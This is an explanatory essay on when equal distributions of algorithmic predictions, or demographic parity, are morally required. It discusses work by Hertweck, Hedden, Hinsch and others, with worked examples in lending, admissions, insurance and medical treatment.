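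*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* contrasts the aim of equalizing groups with an aim drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, reducing the burden on the worst-off group. In its model, giving more weight to equality can lower the better-off group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to the Rawlsian aim never lowers any group's rate. But if the model counts every rejection as a burden, the Rawlsian aim taken to its limit means lending to everyone in B, which would lower B's average score by 33 points in the example. So besides avoiding leveling down, the bank has to measure whether loans help the people who get them.

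The objection is much weaker when places are limited. If a college has 100 places, admitting more people from B requires admitting fewer from A, so A's loss benefits people in B. Some egalitarians would also say that equality has value even when nobody gains from it, though they can accept that other considerations outweigh it.

For scores, the firm can avoid lowering anyone's score by moving B's predictions to A's distribution instead of to the barycenter. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, this raises the extra risk from 21.84 to 31.2. If the scores set salaries, nobody's pay falls, but the firm has to fund a three-point rise in average pay.

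## When equal distributions of predictions are morally required

Parity reduces accuracy, and a firm that refuses to lower anyone's score also has to pay for raising the others. The firm needs a moral reason to accept these losses, and a difference between the groups' predictions isn't enough. Most people who argue for parity look for that reason in what caused the difference.

### Equal groups and faulty records

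Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named two assumptions that people make about such differences. "We're all equal" means that the groups do not differ in the quality a decision should depend on, such as skill at selling. "What you see is what you get" means that the records, such as CVs and test scores, show this quality about equally well in every group. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, work out when these assumptions support parity. The argument is roughly this:

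1. The groups are equal in the quality that matters.
2. The records show a difference between them.
3. So the records are wrong about at least one group.
4. A decision should not create a difference between groups that are in fact equal.
5. So the groups should have the same distribution of decisions.

A firm can seldom check whether the groups are equal, because it sees only the records, which may look the same whether or not the groups really differ. Even if the groups were equal at birth, they may no longer be equal when the firm makes its decision. For example, if members of B went to worse schools, some may now be less skilled than they would have been with better schooling.

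The last step requires more than for the groups to be equal on average, because the distributions of the best predictions also differ when CVs are less informative about one group.

Hertweck and colleagues also object that the framework uses moral words for mathematical properties. It defines a decision as "fair" if people who are similar in the relevant quality get similar decisions. This definition doesn't explain why similarity at the time of the decision should determine fairness when injustice helped produce the differences between people.

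### Equal potential and unjust conditions

To deal with this, they separate a person's potential at birth from the abilities the person later develops. They borrow a lending example from the philosopher Reuben Binns, in which women's records show more missed payments than men's. One possible reason is that lenders gave men more time before marking a payment as late, which is a measurement error. Another is that more women raise children alone and really find it harder to repay.

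Hertweck and colleagues argue that the two cases are morally alike because people should not be disadvantaged by things they are not responsible for. Loan applicants are not responsible for a lender's biased records or for the circumstances in which they grew up. If the groups had the same potential, the difference in repayment must come from those records or circumstances, so it should not affect who gets a loan.

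One objection is that people's choices also shape their abilities. This objection is weaker for groups than for individuals, because if one group makes a certain choice much more often, something probably caused that pattern. But the cause need not be unjust. Suppose parents in one culture read more bedtime stories to their children, who then do better at school. Luck egalitarians, who think inequalities are unjust unless people are responsible for them, would object to the resulting gap. Others see nothing wrong with it. John Rawls accepted inequalities that reflect talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that institutions do as much as possible for the worst off.

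Hertweck and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to unjust conditions. Their rule requires parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and the difference between them comes from measurement error or unjust conditions.

This rule is all or nothing, which makes it harder to defend than partial parity would be. If measurement error explains two points of a ten-point gap and nobody considers the causes of the other eight unjust, the rule still seems to require closing all ten.

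### A cure and a flood

Hertweck and colleagues reject their own rule for a different reason and give two counterexamples. In one, every child starts with the same risk of a painful disorder that greatly shortens life. Discrimination has kept many mothers in group B poor, so they live near chemical factories, and the pollution raises their children's risk. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but leaves the child with migraines about once a month. A test shows with certainty which children need the treatment.

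The groups have equal potential and the difference between them is plainly unjust, so the rule requires parity. Suppose each group has 1,000 pregnancies, and 20 children in B and 10 in A would have the disorder. An accurate doctor treats exactly those 30. To equalize the rates at 15 per group, the doctor would have to leave five sick children in B untreated and give five healthy children in A migraines without any benefit to them.

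Nobody has a complaint against the accurate decisions, because each child gets what is best for that child, whereas under parity at least one person would have a complaint. This objection goes beyond the utilitarian one that parity lowers total welfare, because defending the accurate policy doesn't require weighing one child's loss against another's gain. The injustice is real, but the remedy is to clean the air or help the mothers move.

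The other counterexample involves a flood. Most of group A lives in a dense city and most of group B in the suburbs. Drones rescue far more people per flight in the city, so an algorithm that maximizes the number of lives saved sends nearly all the drones there. Nobody was forced to live where they do, and the groups may have settled apart only because of a mild preference for their own members. Even so, Hertweck and colleagues argue that both groups should have the same prospects of rescue, because everyone needs it equally and nobody deserves to drown for living in a suburb. If they are right, parity can be required even when no injustice caused the groups' different circumstances.

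Hertweck and colleagues admit that this case is less conclusive, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 900 members of A are trapped in the city and 100 members of B in the suburbs. There is time for 60 flights, each of which saves ten people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every flight to the city saves 600 people, all from A. Giving everyone the same chance of rescue saves about 316. Few people would accept 284 more deaths for the sake of parity. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number saved.

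The flood example also supports equal chances for individuals more directly than parity between groups. Sending every flight to the city violates demographic parity only if one group is more likely than the other to live there. If half of each group lived in the suburbs, the policy would satisfy parity, but people in the suburbs would have the same complaint as before.

### Who benefits from a positive decision

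Hertweck and colleagues conclude that whether parity is required depends not only on the causes of a difference but also on who benefits from the decisions. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) develop this idea with three examples in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* An invitation to a job interview helps whoever gets it, if all the applicants are good enough to benefit from an interview. A loan helps people who can repay it but harms people who default. A preventive treatment with severe side effects helps only people who would otherwise become ill.

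Parity equalizes the rates at which groups receive interview invitations, loans or treatments. It equalizes benefits only if these are good for everyone who gets them, which is true of interviews but not of loans or treatments. An interview may still be worth more to someone who is unemployed, so if unemployment is higher in group B, equal invitation rates may not produce equal benefits. Equal invitation rates also do not guarantee equal rates of job offers, and they come too late to make up for poor schooling.

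The paper's title refers to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Equal interview rates may be a sign of fair treatment when a firm has not aimed for them, but once an algorithm enforces them, they are evidence only that the algorithm works.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that unequal predictions are not unfair in themselves. In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label, reports that chance as a score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. The table assumes that the coins land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

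| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 with 75%, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with 60%, 10 with 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Correct among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The algorithm uses only the label, which is the right information and has nothing to do with the room. No other method predicts better. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair. Yet it violates parity, even though the rooms have the same base rate. It also violates every other criterion on a list of eleven except calibration within groups. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

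Projecting these scores to parity would mean choosing by lottery two people with 75% coins in room A and two with 40% coins in room B, and giving all four a score of 57.5%. The algorithm would then predict heads for 12 people in each room, including two in room B whose coins are more likely to land tails. This does not seem to treat anyone more fairly.

Hedden's argument is only about predictions. He accepts that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and that the right response may be to use different thresholds for different groups or to change the conditions in society. For example, a charge for driving into a city at rush hour takes a larger share of poor people's income. The city could exempt some drivers, but it may be better to keep the charge and cut taxes for everyone on a low income. On this view, a lender who thinks the groups should get equal shares of the loans ought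 to change who gets a loan and leave the estimates of who will repay as they are.

### Replies to the coin argument

Several critics reply that social groups are not like rooms. Hedden acknowledges that nobody has oppressed people for being in room B and that the room does not affect how the coins land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone argue that past injustice is itself a reason to object when it makes a model work less well for a group. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who hold that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

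Hedden answers that a single case, however unrealistic, refutes a claim of necessity. That is correct if the claim covers all groups, but the case does not refute the narrower claim that parity is necessary for groups with a history of oppression. Someone who makes the narrower claim still has to explain why this history calls for equal predictions rather than better schools, compensation or different decisions.

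Critics also dispute the exception for calibration. Hedden defends it by arguing that the same score should be equally good evidence about everyone. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias when hiring is done without algorithms, and that algorithms are no different in this respect. Hu, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that unless a score's predictions are perfect, it may be calibrated for women and men but not for every other group to which they belong. If these critics are right, projected scores are not unfair merely because they lose calibration, though they can still mislead a borrower or patient who reads them as forecasts.

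Fleisher takes a middle position in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, arguing that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness and meeting it can be evidence of fairness, but that the strength of the evidence depends on what else one knows. In the coin example, unequal rates are no evidence of bias, because we know the whole procedure is fair. But if a firm has good reason to think that two groups of applicants are equally qualified and that its records are equally informative about both, a large difference in interview rates is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. This makes parity useful for audits, but it does not support enforcing parity automatically, because doing so removes the evidence of a problem while leaving its cause in place.

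### Fair procedures and fair shares

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, separates procedures from outcomes more sharply. For Hinsch, a procedure treats individuals equally if its predictions are equally reliable in every group. Suppose that 20% of the men a bank labels as bad risks would have repaid, but 40% of the women. A woman with this label is then twice as likely as a man with it to have been labeled wrongly. Equal predictive values would rule this out, and Hinsch makes them the only formal test of a fair procedure.

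Hinsch argues that equalized odds fails as a test of the procedure because it compares people by their true outcomes, which the decision maker does not know. An airline passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb, but the security staff don't, and they have to act on the information they have. Demographic parity also fails as a test of the procedure, because it normally conflicts with equal predictive values when base rates differ.

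Hinsch calls equal predictive values an "indisputable" requirement, but the coin example is a problem for this claim. Predictions of heads are right 75% of the time in room A and only 60% of the time in room B. People in B face more errors, but only because their coins are closer to even. This would be unfair if the firm had collected worse information about B, as Hinsch says happens when employers have little data on successful women. But there is no better information to collect about the coins, and the predictions can only become equally reliable if the algorithm ignores some of its information. Whether unequal reliability is unfair therefore depends on its cause, as it does with unequal selection rates.

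The rest of Hinsch's framework concerns distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens. Even a reliable procedure can impose burdens out of proportion to what it achieves. A low credit score due to frequent moves harms a person with little money and education far more than it harms a well-paid professional. The combined effect of many fair decisions can also be unjust, for example if women remain rare in senior management.

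Hinsch, however, rejects the idea of fairness to groups because it would mean that a group could be treated unfairly even if none of its members were. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi suggest an answer in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). A theory of justice describes what each person should receive, but real decisions always fall short of it for some people. Group criteria test whether these shortfalls affect one group more than another.

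In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If each got four, all ten would die, so it is better to save eight. Suppose the ten people belong to two groups of five, and the two left out always come from the same group. Each member of that group has a 40% chance of dying, while members of the other group have none. Individuals in the first group can complain about this, and equal survival rates between the groups would answer their complaint. Parity in this case is a requirement about how to share the medicine and implies nothing about how to predict who needs it.

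A distribution can also be fair without reflecting real differences in risk. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are much more likely to carry something forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against Eva, who holds that a group's average score should always reflect its base rate. Scanning everyone satisfies parity, and many people would find it less fair to scan only the passengers whom a model scores as high-risk.

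Hinsch gives a different reason to care about numbers in senior management and politics. People in these positions make decisions that affect everyone, and their judgment tends to reflect the interests of people like them, so groups should be represented proportionally. Demographic parity among applicants does not achieve this when few members of a group apply, as Kong's example of the philosophy program showed.

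### A rule for a just world

Other critics object to starting from an idea of a fair outcome. In political philosophy, ideal theorists describe a just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Non-ideal theorists start from a particular injustice and ask what caused it, what would help and who should act. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* argues that most work on fair algorithms is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose a pattern they would expect in a fair world, measure how far an algorithm departs from it, and adjust the algorithm until the gap is small.

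Making an unjust society resemble a just one in one respect need not make it more just. People in an ideal society might not need to take account of race, but that does not mean an unjust society should abolish policies that use race to repair past discrimination. Similarly, a just society might have equal selection rates, but enforcing them now may leave the causes of inequality in place or do new harm.

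A parity figure also misses injustices that do not depend on how other people are treated. A judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, satisfies parity but wrongs many of them. The figure also does not settle who is responsible for a difference between groups. If unequal schooling explains why fewer applicants from group B are qualified, the employer, the schools or the government might be the one that should bear the cost of correcting this. Companies can also use a parity figure to deflect criticism. The hiring platform Pymetrics described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" on the basis of demographic parity alone.

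The critique doesn't rule out the projection, but it is a good reason not to apply it automatically, especially because the projection's guarantee holds whatever caused the gap. Non-ideal theorists treat a norm such as parity as a hypothesis about what would help, and revise it if it fails. An employer could try parity in one round of hiring, track how the new hires fare, and keep the adjustment if it reduces the injustice it was meant to address. But decisions can seldom wait until the causes are clear, and the critique offers little guidance in the meantime.

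### Parity among comparable people

A firm can compare members of different groups who are alike in some legitimate respect, rather than whole groups. Suppose a university admits 60% of applicants to engineering and 20% of applicants to law, whatever their group. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B apply to engineering and the rest apply to law, the university admits 52% of A and 28% of B. These rates violate demographic parity but satisfy parity conditional on the program.

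Comparing applicants only within programs is good enough only if the program is a legitimate reason for the difference. If B's schools do not teach the mathematics that engineering requires, this comparison hides the problem. A firm that may choose which factors to hold fixed can explain away almost any disparity. The choice can also be hard in principle. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that traits such as majoring in mathematics are partly what it means socially to be a man. If so, holding the major fixed would remove part of the difference being examined.

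Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. The comparison is with a whole alternative life, in which anything that group membership affects, such as schooling and test results, may also differ. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects a claim, published the year before, that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity.

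### Projection for counterfactual fairness

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, show that the criteria are nevertheless closely related under certain causal assumptions. Their example is a university that predicts students' grades. Let V be a student's underlying ability. To imagine a student in another group, they keep V fixed, switch the group and draw a new record from those of students in that group with the same ability. A predictor is counterfactually fair if the switch leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. They prove that this is the same as demographic parity at every level of ability:

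P(g ≤ t | V = v, S = A) = P(g ≤ t | V = v, S = B) for every t and v

The best predictor is therefore the usual projection, carried out separately at each level:

g(x, s) = Σ_t p_t Q_{t|v}(F_{s|v}(η(x, s)))

F_{s|v} and Q_{t|v} are the usual distribution and quantile functions, calculated only among students with ability v. The next table compares the two kinds of projection for groups of equal size, each with one student of every type.

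| Student | A before | B before | A after ordinary projection | B after ordinary projection | Both after projection by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More able, stronger record | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| More able, weaker record | 80 | 50 | 70 | 55 | 65 |
| Less able, stronger record | 60 | 60 | 55 | 70 | 60 |
| Less able, weaker record | 50 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Both methods satisfy demographic parity, but the ordinary projection gives the more able students in A predictions of 80 and 70, and those in B predictions of 80 and 55. It also keeps one of B's less able students well above one of its more able ones, because it preserves the order of the original predictions. The projection by ability treats equally able students alike across groups, but it increases the extra risk from 62.5 to 87.5.

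This result depends on assumptions that the ordinary projection does not need:

- Ability has the same distribution in every group.
- Ability and group affect the outcome only through the features in the record.
- A known function recovers each student's ability exactly from the record and the group.

Assuming that ability is equally distributed across groups is a version of the "we're all equal" assumption, applied to potential. It is also why the new method satisfies ordinary parity. If the distributions of predictions match at every level of ability, and the same share of each group is at each level, the overall distributions must match too. If the distribution of ability or of its estimate differs between groups, the overall distributions may differ.

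Ability is continuous, so the method divides it into intervals and projects the predictions within each. Students in a narrower interval are more alike, but there are fewer of them. With the best interval width, and if predictions change smoothly with ability, the bound on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The researchers also prove that no method can estimate the ideal predictor at a faster rate in the worst case.

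They tested the method on the law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute. They estimated ability in two ways, with an explicit causal model and with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables. The table gives each result as a multiple of the unadjusted model's figure. The gaps are squared Wasserstein distances.

| Estimate of ability | Method | Prediction error | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
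|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ordinary projection | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Projection by ability | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Neural network | Ordinary projection | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Neural network | Projection by ability | 1.002 | 0.2 | 0.769 |

The new method removed nearly all of both gaps with the causal model, but left more than three quarters of the overall gap with the neural network. This is probably because the network's estimates of ability themselves differ by race, so comparing students of "equal ability" leaves most of the racial gap in place. Ordinary projection then appears to make matters much worse, because it closes a gap that, by the network's estimates, reflects ability.

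We cannot tell from the data alone which estimate is right. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate of ability depends on the group. Someone who distrusts test scores as a measure of ability will probably also distrust an estimate derived from them.

### University admission

In US higher education, the shares of East Asian and Black students both differ from what parity with white students would require, so a parity check treats both differences as violations. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* points out that East Asian students do well despite a history of discrimination, while discrimination helps explain why Black students are underrepresented. The rule based on unjust conditions therefore supports an adjustment for Black students but gives no reason to reduce the number of East Asian students.

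How large the adjustment should be depends partly on whether admission helps the people who get it. A program that is too demanding for a student's current skills can harm that student. As in the earlier scholarship example, a university can admit more students from B and still use its original predictions to decide who needs extra teaching, which is consistent with Hedden's point about predictions. Hinsch's argument for representation may also apply, since many graduates go on to positions of power, but applying it would mean comparing the student body with the population, not with the pool of applicants.

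### Insurance pricing

Women cause fewer car accidents than men on average, but according to Hinsch they pay the same for insurance because insurers are not allowed to take gender into account. Suppose expected claims average $600 a year for men and $400 for women, and an insurer has equal numbers of both. Under parity both groups pay $500 on average, so women pay an average of $100 a year towards the cost of men's accidents. Nothing suggests that unjust conditions make men drive worse, so the arguments for parity so far give women no reason to accept this.

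Health insurance may be different. Suppose a hereditary disease is more common in B. The groups do not have equal potential, so the rule that Hertweck and colleagues tested does not require parity. But nobody is responsible for their genes, so a luck egalitarian would want both groups to pay the same premiums. As with the flood, this argument does not depend on past injustice. It also applies to individuals, since a member of A with the disease has as good a claim to an affordable premium as a member of B.

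In insurance, it also helps to separate predictions from prices. The insurer needs accurate forecasts of claims to hold enough money in reserve, but it does not have to base premiums on them. Projected premiums bring in the same total as the original ones if the same people stay insured. If cover is voluntary, some low-risk customers may leave when their premiums rise, so equal premiums may require compulsory cover.

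### Disease risk

When there is enough treatment for everyone and it helps only people who are ill, the positions largely agree that accurate predictions are best, as in the examples of diabetes screening and the children's disorder. Weerts and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a group that has more disease because its members lack access to good food.

When a treatment is scarce, giving equal claims equal weight can violate demographic parity. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, 20 people in A and 60 in B are ill, and a hospital has only 40 doses of a drug. If everyone who is ill has an equal claim, each should have a 50% chance of treatment, which means about 10 doses for A and 30 for B. This gives parity among the people who need the drug (equal true positive rates), but not between the groups as a whole. Giving 20 doses to each group would treat everyone who is ill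 in A but only a third of those who are ill in B.
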